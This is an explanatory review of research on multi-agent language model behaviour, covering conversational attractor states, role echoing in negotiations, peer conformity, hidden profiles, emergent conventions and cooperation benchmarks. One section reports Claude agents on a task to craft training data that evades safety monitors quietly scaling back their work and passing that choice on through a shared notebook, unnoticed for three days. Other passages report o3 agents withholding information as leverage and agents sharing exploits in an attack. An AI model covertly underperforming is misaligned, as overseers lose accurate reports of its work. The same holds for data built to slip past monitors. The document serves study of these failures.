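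*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a controlled comparison, supports the idea that a conversation's end state depends on the model. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against another model. Debates between copies moved towards a stable region that varied with the model rather than the topic. Debates between different models usually ended somewhere between the two models' regions.

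Mixed pairs may also repeat themselves less than identical pairs. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader ran the saved conversations through a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. Files from mixed pairs, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash, shrank by a factor of three to four. Most files from identical pairs shrank by a factor of nine or more, and one by a factor of 57. The reader called this a crude heuristic, since a file that holds more or longer conversations also compresses better. But the mixed pair that Maiti and colleagues studied usually looped.

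### Why conversations settle

A common explanation is that each model's output becomes the other's input, models tend to continue patterns in their context, training rewards agreeableness, and no person is there to redirect the conversation. The first part is how the experiments are set up, but the evidence for the other three varies.

The most thorough test is Kong, Lai and colleagues' *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026). They had three instances of one model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, role or reward, and ran this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Unlike the models in Maiti and colleagues' experiment, these agents could remember the conversation. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote changed little, with an average cosine distance of 0.192 between the first ten rounds and the last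 500. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word. On one measure of the variety of meanings, the models scored 0.313 below the Reddit discussions, but their score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of a conversation. The two comparisons divide the text differently, so they are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that most of the narrowness was there from the start. Reddit users also bring in news and experiences from outside the discussion, which the models could not do.

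Kong and colleagues' results fit the idea that models continue the patterns in their context. A single model building on its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the effect doesn't require a partner. The researchers also examined attention heads in Llama 3 8B, the components that determine which parts of the context the model draws on. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and make the model more likely to repeat what came next. In 61% of the 759 cases they examined, the repeated text was the model's top prediction. They describe this feedback as a candidate mechanism. Disabling the heads and seeing whether conversations stayed more varied would be a more direct test.

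Most of the evidence is against agreeableness as the explanation for narrowing. Kong and colleagues reduced Llama 3 8B's bias towards compliance by 58% by altering its internal activity, and the conversations narrowed just as before. They also narrowed with two models that hobbyists had retrained to refuse less. Maiti and colleagues' base models had no training in agreeableness and still looped. Agreeableness could still explain why Claude's conversations filled up with gratitude in particular. But conversations don't always become warmer as they narrow. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, three models became warmer in tone over time, while GPT-5.6-Luna became more detached.

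Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post, offers a conjecture about the content. It proposes that Claude has a slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, too small to notice in an ordinary reply, which grows when each reply builds on the last. Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let *x* be the warmth of a message, and suppose that each reply keeps a share *g* of the previous message's warmth and adds a small amount *b* of its own:

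*x*ₜ₊₁ = *g* *x*ₜ + *b*

If *g* is between 0 and 1, the warmth settles at *b*/(1 − *g*) regardless of how the conversation began. With *b* = 0.05, it settles at 0.1 if *g* is 0.5, but at 1.0 if *g* is 0.95. A small bias can grow twentyfold if the models carry over most of what they read. If two models have the same *g* but different values of *b*, they settle between the levels that each would reach with a copy of itself, much as the mixed debates did.

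Real conversations vary in many more ways than this, but they may approach their end state along a similar curve. Kong and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the first 50 rounds of each conversation and used it to predict where the distance from the starting point would level off. The average error was 0.060, nearly a third of the average distance of 0.192, so the curve describes only part of what happens.

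A person would probably prevent the drift, since people get bored, change the subject and leave, but these experiments don't test that. A brief interruption may not be enough. Kong and colleagues injected random material every 30 rounds, and this didn't reliably widen the conversation. The twelve other kinds of change they tried didn't either, including mixing models from different developers and telling the agents to be diverse. Training a model to produce varied output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one degenerated into its own repeated nonsense.

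The warmth of these conversations is weak evidence that the models regard each other favourably. A reader of the Alignment Forum post asked whether the point where a conversation ends up reveals what a model prefers, since no user is steering. Another replied that small biases at each step could lead there without any such preference, just as someone can finish a bowl of crisps without wanting the last ones. Instances of Claude Opus 4 thanked each other, but later Claude models, in almost the same set-up, mostly exchanged single emoji or struggled to say goodbye. If Anthropic had tested only Opus 4, the gratitude might have looked like a lasting attitude towards other copies.

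### Echoing in negotiations

A task gives a conversation some direction, but agents can still repeat each other. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) compares 12 pairs of agents, with one agent in each pair acting as designer and the other as programmer on a game. Some pairs ended up in generic discussion, and others repeated each other. Of the repetitive pairs, only the one made up of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct solution.

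Echoing is harder to notice, because the conversation stays on topic and usually reaches a result. In the main study of it, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce paired 22 versions of a customer's agent with three versions of a seller's agent, and ran the 66 resulting configurations in more than 2,500 conversations. The agents bargained over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies, and a fourth scenario had a doctor and a patient. Each agent had its own tools and private scoring rule, and all it could see of the other agent was its messages.

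In one hotel conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash represented the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for $20, which would bring the price to $160 a night. The customer's agent replied as if it were the hotel. It said, "I've saved that offer for you", listed what the hotel's agent would get for its money, and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent did not point out the mix-up and confirmed the booking at $160.

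Across the three commercial scenarios, the rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, at 64–73% in every scenario, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Size and recency don't explain the differences, since the two Llama 3.1 models, among the oldest in the study, echoed in only 9% and 12% of conversations. Models that reasoned before each reply echoed slightly less often, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7% for the others, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

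### How far to trust the rates

GPT-4o labeled which conversations contained echoing. To check the labels, people reviewed 150 conversations, chosen so that about half were ones GPT-4o had flagged, and agreed with 91.1% of the labels. They confirmed about 87% of the flags, and GPT-4o had flagged 95% of the conversations in which they found echoing. This implies that roughly 4% of the conversations it had not flagged contained echoing. If the same error rates applied to every model, a reported echoing rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 62%, and a reported 5% to about 9%. The differences between models would shrink somewhat but remain large.

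The choice of judge matters more. On one set of 300 conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28%, Claude Haiku in 41% and GPT-4.1 in 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their rates may be too low. The human review suggests otherwise, because correcting GPT-4o's 28% for the errors that people found barely changes it. But the reviewers were AI researchers using the same written criteria as the judge, so their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria were good. The criteria rely heavily on phrasing, so a customer's agent could be flagged for thanking the hotel for its business even while bargaining well for the customer.

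The models are also old. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1, all of which now have successors. GPT-5's low rate may mean that echoing is becoming rarer, but one model is weak evidence of a trend. The study still shows that capable models can fail in this way, and researchers can use its method to test newer ones.

### Why an agent changes sides

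Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as mirroring the partner, but an agent that seems to echo may instead be falling back on its training as an assistant. A hotel's agent does much the same job as an ordinary AI assistant, so when the customer's agent in the hotel example offered further help, it could have been doing either. More of the echoing came from customers' agents than from sellers' agents, which fits the second explanation, although the researchers tested many more versions of the customer's agent. They also suspect that training data emphasises the business side of such conversations. A better test would pair a customer's agent with a partner that doesn't talk like service staff, such as another customer. An agent that mirrors would still talk like a customer, while one that had fallen back on its training would start offering help.

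The timing of echoing also has more than one possible explanation. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as conversations went on, which the researchers suggest may be because the agent's original instructions lose influence over time. But most conversations lasted only nine or ten turns, so turn 7.6 is close to the end, when someone has to sum up the deal. In a shop or hotel, the seller normally does this, so a customer's agent that sums up the deal mayslip into the seller's role. The customer's agent in the hotel example switched roles at that point. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around the third or fourth turn, which is early for instructions to have lost influence. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by making the bargaining longer without changing how the deal closes.

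Echoing was less common between doctor and patient. Only GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and the smaller Llama 3.1 model (30%) echoed at all. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps agents keep their roles. That can't fully explain the results, since the smaller Llama model echoed far more here than in the commercial scenarios.

Clearer instructions did not reliably prevent echoing. The strongest version of the customer's prompt said that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success. Some models improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate was at least 64% with every prompt. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns disrupted the conversation.

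A fixed format for replies worked better. Before writing each message, the agent had to describe its own role briefly in a separate field, and the software passed on only the message. The rate fell to about 9%. The format may work partly because it always puts the agent's own role among the last things in its context before it writes. But the 9% covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine the format with tools. The highest earlier rates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two headline figures, 70% and 9%, do not compare the same models.

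### Who loses when an agent echoes

Echoing did not stop agents from closing deals. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and conversations with echoing were only slightly longer than the rest (9.6 turns against 8.7). Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so a company that tracked only completed bookings would have counted every case they found as a success. For the same reason, the 93% figure doesn't show whether echoing affects the chance of a deal.

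Under the private scoring rules that Shekkizhar and colleagues print for the hotel scenario, the customer's agent gains a point for every dollar below $150 and loses one for every dollar above. It also gets 5 points for Wi-Fi and 3 for late checkout. The room with Wi-Fi at $140 would have scored 10 + 5 = 15. The deal it accepted, which added late checkout and raised the price to $160, scored −10 + 5 + 3 = −2. The agent gave up 20 points on price for an extra worth 3, and the hotel's agent gained up to 3 points on its own scale from the sale.

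Echoing can also cost the other side money. In a car sale, the dealer's agent, running on GPT-4o, asked $35,500 for a Toyota and offered a backup camera for another $500. The customer's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent called this a great deal and started the paperwork, giving up $1,000. In a supply negotiation, the supplier's agent could not find the requested battery cells in its catalogue, so the customer's agent, running on o3, formally offered to supply 100,000 of them for $320,000, though it had none to sell.

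An agent that keeps its role can still get a poor deal. In another hotel conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 spoke as a customer throughout, asked for a discount and settled on a room with breakfast for $175. If the same scoring rule applied, that deal was worth −25 + 5 + 3 = −17, compared with −2 for the agent that had echoed. Both conversations were friendly and ended in a booking. Judging whether either deal served the customer would require comparing the final terms with instructions that only the customer's agent could see.

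## Why do groups of agents end up thinking and acting alike?

A group of agents can become alike in at least three ways. Agents that run on the same model may make the same choices without any contact. An agent may also conform, giving up its own answer when the rest of the group disagrees, or imitate, taking up a behaviour because it sees others using it. These causes call for different remedies. For example, building a group from several models could make its members' choices more varied, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deferring to the majority.

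Timing often helps to identify the cause. Copies of one model can agree before they exchange any messages. A conforming agent starts with its own answer and changes it after seeing the others'. An imitated behaviour starts with one or a few agents and then spreads to the rest.

### Copies that agree before they meet

While testing groups of agents for other purposes, Anthropic came across several striking cases of agents acting alike because of their common origin. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model had to build a computer game. Eighteen of them decided to create a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They had little opportunity to copy each other because all 30 came online at the same time.

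In another experiment, agents wrote short stories, with no guidance on subject, and criticised each other's work. In more than one run, several agents titled their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs can't influence each other, so the repeated title is good evidence that the similarity comes from the agents' common origin.

Agents didn't necessarily become more varied when they could talk to each other. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects could have warned each other about problems, but they ran into similar failures.

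Common origin is a less certain explanation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This greatly reduced their rewards, because defection earns a high reward only against a partner that cooperates. The agents could send each other messages, so they may have influenced each other. They may also have responded to something in the game that would make any self-interested player defect, such as an approaching final round.

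According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so agents that are similar in all three act similarly. It expects even agents from mixed backgrounds to vary less than people in the same situation.

Unlike these examples, the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues shows how much more alike copies are than people or mixed groups of models, because it compared all three. Copies matched far more often than people, even when matching lost them points.

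Shared errors reduce the value of asking several agents the same question. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the group takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent. Agreement among copies of the same agent may also make an answer seem more certain than it is, because five matching answers look like five independent pieces of evidence.

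### Giving way to peers

To measure conformity, an experimenter needs to know what an agent would have answered alone. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS for this purpose. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without any company. It then gets the question together with answers from several peers and a record of earlier rounds. The peers are scripted, and their answers depend on the model's own:

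| Peer's behaviour | If the model was right alone | If the model was wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeats the right answer | Repeats the wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Gives the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible | Gives a different, plausible wrong answer |
| Easy opposition | Gives the wrong answer that the model finds least plausible | Gives the right answer |

Song and colleagues also estimated how confident the model was. They ran each question several times while switching off random parts of the network, averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each option, and calculated the entropy of the result:

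*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out. With four options, entropy is 1.39 if the model gives each option 25%, and about 0.17 if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. The researchers counted answers with above-median entropy as low-confidence.

To give the model a reason to trust its peers or not, the prompt includes a record of earlier questions with the model's answers and the peers' answers. The peers agree with the model in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those rounds, and Song and colleagues call this percentage the trust level. It depends on agreement with the model, whether or not the peers were right. An agent that judged reliability this way would trust copies of itself too much, since copies agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

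Two measures describe how the model's answers change. Resistance, *R*, is the share of its right answers that it keeps when it sees the peers. Utility, *U*, is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. If the model's accuracy alone is *A*, its accuracy with peers is

*A*′ = *AR* + (1 − *A*)*U*

For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, then keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 7 percentage points and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 69%. The model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it abandons right ones, but it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

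Song and colleagues found that models typically lost more right answers than they gained through correction. This is partly because the benchmark chooses each peer's behaviour at random from the three in the table, so about a third of the peers' answers are right whether or not the model's own answer was. A model that ignored its peers would lose no right answers, so the losses do show that the models gave way to bad ones. But they don't show what would happen in a group whose members were usually better informed than the model.

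The researchers also tried to make models better at handling peers. They told models to be confident and independent, asked them to reflect on their first response, and trained them on correct answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good answers, led to the best overall performance. It worked best when training included peers' answers and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

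Song and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this made the models more susceptible to their peers. They say in the introduction that robustness was maintained, but in the abstract that it fell, and in the discussion of the results that reinforcement learning often widened the gap between accuracy alone and accuracy with peers. They measure robustness as the change in accuracy with peers relative to accuracy alone, (*A*′ − *A*)/*A*. By this measure, a model can become less robust and still give more right answers with peers. If training raised its accuracy from 60% to 75% alone and from 57% to 67.5% with peers, the relative loss would double from 5% to 10%.

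KAIROS dates from August 2025, and later models may resist bad answers better. Scripted peers can't explain their answers or respond to an objection. An agent that accepts their answers may be less willing to do so when it can ask for reasons, or more willing if the reasons are persuasive.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In a discussion among real agents, one member may have a fact that nobody else has, and the group will choose badly unless that member shares it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben, and every fact about them counts equally. All four know the same two good things about Ana. Each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't.

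| | Points for Ana | Points for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Known to each agent | 2 | 1 |
| Known to the four together | 2 | 4 |

Before the discussion, all four agents prefer Ana, although their combined evidence favors Ben. An agent must hear two of the others' private facts before Ben leads Ana in its view, by 3 points to 2.

Discussion can fail here even if no agent is under pressure to agree. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact it knows, a given point in Ana's favour, which four agents know, has a 76% chance of coming up. A given point in Ben's favour, which only one knows, has a 30% chance. An agent has about a 22% chance of hearing two or more of the other three private facts, compared with about 97% if agents mentioned each fact with a probability of 90%.

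Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed and then voted on a choice between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100% of the time.

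The single agent's success shows that the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups must therefore have failed because of how they shared or used their facts. With 400 episodes per model, sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest.

The groups' 17–36% success rate doesn't necessarily mean that discussion misled the agents, even though a single coin toss would choose the better option half the time. Some of the failures could be ties, because four voters can split two against two and Anthropic counted only a majority for the better option as a success. If each of the four agents tossed a coin, a majority would choose the better option in only 5 of 16 cases, or 31%.

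Anthropic compares the results with research on people, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. People may never volunteer their private facts, or may mention them but not press them once a consensus has formed. The agents' scores alone don't show which happened more often. An experimenter could find out by automatically adding every private fact to the discussion. If the groups then chose well, the problem was that agents hadn't shared their facts. If they still chose badly, the agents were probably deferring to the consensus.

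The first consensus also arises partly because all four agents run on the same model and see the same shared facts, so they are likely to begin with the same preference for the same reasons. Suppose an agent initially considers both candidates equally likely to be the better choice, and its three peers, each right 70% of the time, all prefer Ana. If the peers' errors are independent, their agreement makes the odds in Ana's favour (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1. If they share all their errors, the odds are only 7 to 3. An agent with private evidence that favours Ben by 4 to 1 should therefore switch to Ana if its peers' errors are independent, but stay with Ben if they share all their errors.

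Anthropic reports that more intelligent models did better on this task. Mythos 5's score shows that groups of copies can often solve hidden profiles. But Mythos 5 scored far higher than every other model, and the results don't show whether its lead came from greater capability or from something particular to how Anthropic trained it.

### How a group settles on a convention

Copying can also help a group, especially when its members need to agree and it doesn't matter what they agree on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). In each round, two agents are paired at random, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Each agent remembers its own recent rounds but has no information about the group as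 a whole.

The groups settled on a shared name without any agent organising it. Once a name is slightly more common than the others, an agent is more likely to match by choosing it, and each agent that switches makes the name more common still. The agents benefit from matching, so they may be copying out of self-interest rather than a tendency to mimic.

Groups sometimes favoured particular names even when agents tested alone had no preference among them. Small differences in how agents respond to success and failure can build up over many encounters. A developer who tested only single agents would miss this kind of bias.

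Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. When there were enough of them, the whole group abandoned its convention. A simple model shows how a minority can do this. Suppose a share *c* of a large group is committed to the new name, and every other agent uses whichever of the two names it met more often in its last five encounters. If a share *x*ₜ of the group uses the new name now, the share at the next step is

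*x*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + (1 − *c*) *P*(*x*ₜ)

where *P*(*x*) is the chance of meeting the new name at least three times in five encounters:

*P*(*x*) = 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵

A committed minority of 15% spreads the new name to only about 20% of the group, but if the minority is 20%, the whole group adopts it. The tipping point is a little under 17%. A minority this small can succeed because some ordinary agents happen to meet several of its members in a row, switch to the new name, and then spread it themselves.

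Language models don't follow this rule exactly, and in the experiments the size of the minority needed varied by model. The models were versions of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced, so their exact thresholds probably don't apply to current agents. But the mechanism is general, and a few stubborn agents can influence a group that favors agreement, which might correct a bad convention or replace a good one.

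### When the successful pass on their strategies

In the naming game, agents benefit from doing what others do. Imitation has less predictable effects when an agent copies whoever earned the most. Vallinder and Hughes tested this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024). One agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, and the recipient gets twice the amount donated. A group grows richer if its members donate, but each agent would keep more by giving nothing. Donors had some information about how the recipient had treated others, so a reputation for generosity could lead others to give an agent more.

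After several rounds, the richer half of the agents survived into the next generation. New agents replaced the rest and received the survivors' strategies as advice before forming their own. Cooperation rose clearly over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Even groups of the same model varied considerably between runs.

Copying successful agents doesn't by itself favour generosity. Suppose two agents start with 10 units each, and one gives 5, which are doubled on receipt, and gets nothing back. The generous agent ends with 5 units and the selfish one with 20, so the next generation would learn from the selfish agent. Generosity can spread only if generous agents receive more in return, for instance because donors refuse to help recipients with a record of selfishness.

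This experiment is mainly of historical interest, because all three models have newer successors. It can't establish that Claude models in general become more cooperative over generations. It also built imitation into the rules by giving new agents the survivors' strategies. Giving new agents the strategies of randomly chosen predecessors instead would show how much of the change came from copying success and how much from receiving any advice at all.

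### A doubt that spread through a shared notebook

Agents can also pass on a reason not to do something. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a blog post about that document, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. Their task was to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developer's intentions. Software scored the data they produced, and researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly.

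One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was concerned the task amounted to improving data so that it could get past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and recorded the decision in the notebook. Several later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal, so the automated system raised no alarm. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found out why.

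The order of events suggests imitation, since one agent wrote down its decision and others then acted the same way. But the agents were all instances of Claude working on the same task, so they might have developed the same doubt independently. Reading the entry may have prompted an objection that each agent would have endorsed anyway, or the agents may have deferred to the one that wrote it. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by running the task again with the entry removed from some agents' notebooks. If those agents stopped looking for new techniques just as often, the entry wasn't the cause.

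Whether the agents did anything wrong is also open to dispute. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic had asked for innovative ways to make models misaligned, which could be used for harm as well as for safety research. He questions whether Anthropic should want Claude to comply with such a request. He agrees that quietly doing less than the task requires could become dangerous, and argues that Claude should be free to refuse openly. He guesses that the failure lay in Anthropic's process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, rather than in Claude's alignment.

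The agents had at least written their decision where people could read it. A larger concern is that future agents might pass on such doubts in a form that people don't read or can't understand. A shared notebook helps agents avoid repeating each other's work, but it also lets one agent's judgement, good or bad, affect every later agent.

### When copying helps and when it spreads error

Copying is most useful when the group needs a common rule and several rules would work equally well. Agents that share files need to agree on names and formats, and agents that share a machine need to agree on whose turn it is to use it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle these rules. It says whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

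On factual questions, agents usually do better if they form their own judgements before seeing anyone else's. If the second agent in a discussion repeats the first, its agreement adds no evidence, but a third agent may count it as a second opinion. An error can spread this way even if every agent is trying to be helpful. Asking for independent answers first would reduce conformity, though copies of the same model might still start with the same mistake. Adding other models could help with that if their errors differ.

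Some tasks require agents to behave differently even when they agree about the facts. If every agent tries to use a shared machine at the same moment, they will all wait, even though each may be acting reasonably. These agents need a division of labour, as Riedl's number-guessing agents did. Copies of the same model can develop one. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, for example, the agents learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

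Copying that helps the agents may harm other people. Competing sellers can raise prices for their customers by matching each other's prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a security incident in which agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. Learning from each other made the agents more capable, which made the attack more effective.

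Making agents more sceptical wouldn't by itself solve these problems, because an agent that is harder for a liar to mislead may also dismiss the one agent that has the decisive fact. Anthropic therefore argues that trust should depend on the source and the situation, as it often does among people. Courts, for example, give less weight to testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no comparable institutions, and often no record of which agents were right before.

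## Do agents cooperate when they can, and does it last?

Agents that share a goal usually try to cooperate, but many do it badly, and a few hold back even when they lose nothing by helping. When each agent has its own score to maximise, recent models tend to defect unless something makes cooperation worthwhile. Results are easiest to interpret in tasks where helping has no downside, because self-interest then gives no reason to refuse.

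### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues built such a task. Ten agents running on the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as department budgets, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four randomly chosen pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can send as many messages as they like, and they keep their own copy of anything they share. The researchers instruct every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

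The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. Software that followed this policy completed 204. The table gives each model's output as a share of that maximum, first when the agents did everything themselves and then when software took over one side of the exchange.

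| Model | Agents do everything | Software sends all requests | Software answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The more capable o3 did far worse than o3-mini, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a public ranking of general capability was only 0.16. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.8.

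### Unwilling or unable

The last two columns help separate unwillingness from incompetence. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software sent the requests and o3 only had to decide whether to answer them, output was 15% of the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at getting what it needed.

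Moderate withholding can greatly reduce how often an agent gets everything it needs for a task. When software sent the requests, o3 answered about 62% of them. If each of the four pieces for a task arrives independently with a probability of 0.62, all four arrive together only 0.62⁴ ≈ 15% of the time. This is only a rough guide to what happened, because missing pieces may still come in a later round.

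Unwillingness explains o3-mini's results less well. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, although being asked more often shouldn't make a willing agent less productive. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95%, and submitting a finished task doesn't depend on willingness to help others. A likely explanation is that the number of automatic requests made it lose track. If so, this condition makes o3-mini look less willing to cooperate than it is, and may do the same for other models.

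The agents' private reasoning supports the same distinction. Yadav and colleagues searched it for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5 mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the task rewarded bargaining. A keyword search can't establish a motive, but the o3 results are consistent with how its agents behaved. The o3-mini results provide no evidence that its agents withheld information on purpose.

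### What a small reward changes

To test whether agents withheld information out of indifference, Yadav and colleagues paid them $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what they earned for completing a task. The number of completed tasks rose from 34 to 100 for o3 and from 79 to 137 for GPT-5 mini. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared almost everything.

A purely self-interested agent would now answer every request, yet o3 still completed less than half of the possible 204 tasks, so indifference doesn't explain the whole problem. Competition could explain some of the remaining shortfall. The recipient of four pieces earns $10,000, or $2,500 per piece, so sharing a piece for $1,000 still puts an agent that wants to finish ahead at a disadvantage. But o3 also failed to submit nearly a quarter of the tasks it could have completed, which was simply poor play.

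Telling agents exactly what to do also helped. With the three-part policy written into the instructions, GPT-5 mini's output doubled to 157 tasks, DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94 to 166, and o3's rose to 63. The instructions added no reward, so some agents had probably failed to work out what cooperating required. The clearer instructions raised output more than the bonus did for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, but less for o3.

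Several models also did better when they couldn't see how much the others had earned, with GPT-5 mini's output rising by 49%. Seeing a rival's earnings may have made the agents competitive, but the change that hid earnings also removed the agents' past thoughts and public messages, so the improvement could have come from a shorter, clearer context.

### Willing partners who work badly together

Agents can fail to cooperate even when neither has anything to gain by not cooperating. In Davidson and colleagues' divided maze, two agents each get a partial map of a 6 × 6 grid, and the two maps together show every square. The researchers tested 32 models alone with the full map, alone with both partial maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. The last two conditions provide the same total information, so any drop in performance from one to the other reflects the difficulty of collaborating.

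If the shortest route is *a* steps long and the agents end up *b* steps from the goal, their score is

(*a* − *b*)/*a*

Nearly all the models scored lower on the mazes when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, a drop that Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap. Stopping two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents only 0.39.

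Misunderstandings explain part of it. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), but its partner read them as (column, row). Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Stronger models more often began by explaining their coordinates and describing their whole map.

The opening message made a large difference. An o3 agent paired with GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-4.1 mini opened one conversation with a vague suggestion to move right, and o3 became a worse partner by copying this step-by-step approach instead of setting out its map.

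This suggested a remedy that Davidson and colleagues call relay inference. A strong model writes only the opening message, then a weaker model takes over. One message from o3 substantially improved later play between two weaker agents, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze and couldn't have given them the route. Bringing o3 in after a poor start helped less.

Cooperating well can also require disagreement. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that a square was a wall and proposed turning back. Grok 3 mini pointed out that this contradicted the map Gemini had already described, and Gemini admitted its mistake. The odds of disagreement were about 40% lower between copies of the same model than in mixed pairs. Less disagreement may save time, but it gives each agent fewer chances to catch the other's errors.

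### Sharing code without sharing files

Larger projects make coordination harder because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they proposed changes through pull requests. A pull request adds code to the main version only when someone merges it.

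The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, produced many changes but struggled to combine them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. As groups grew, a smaller share of changes reached the main version.

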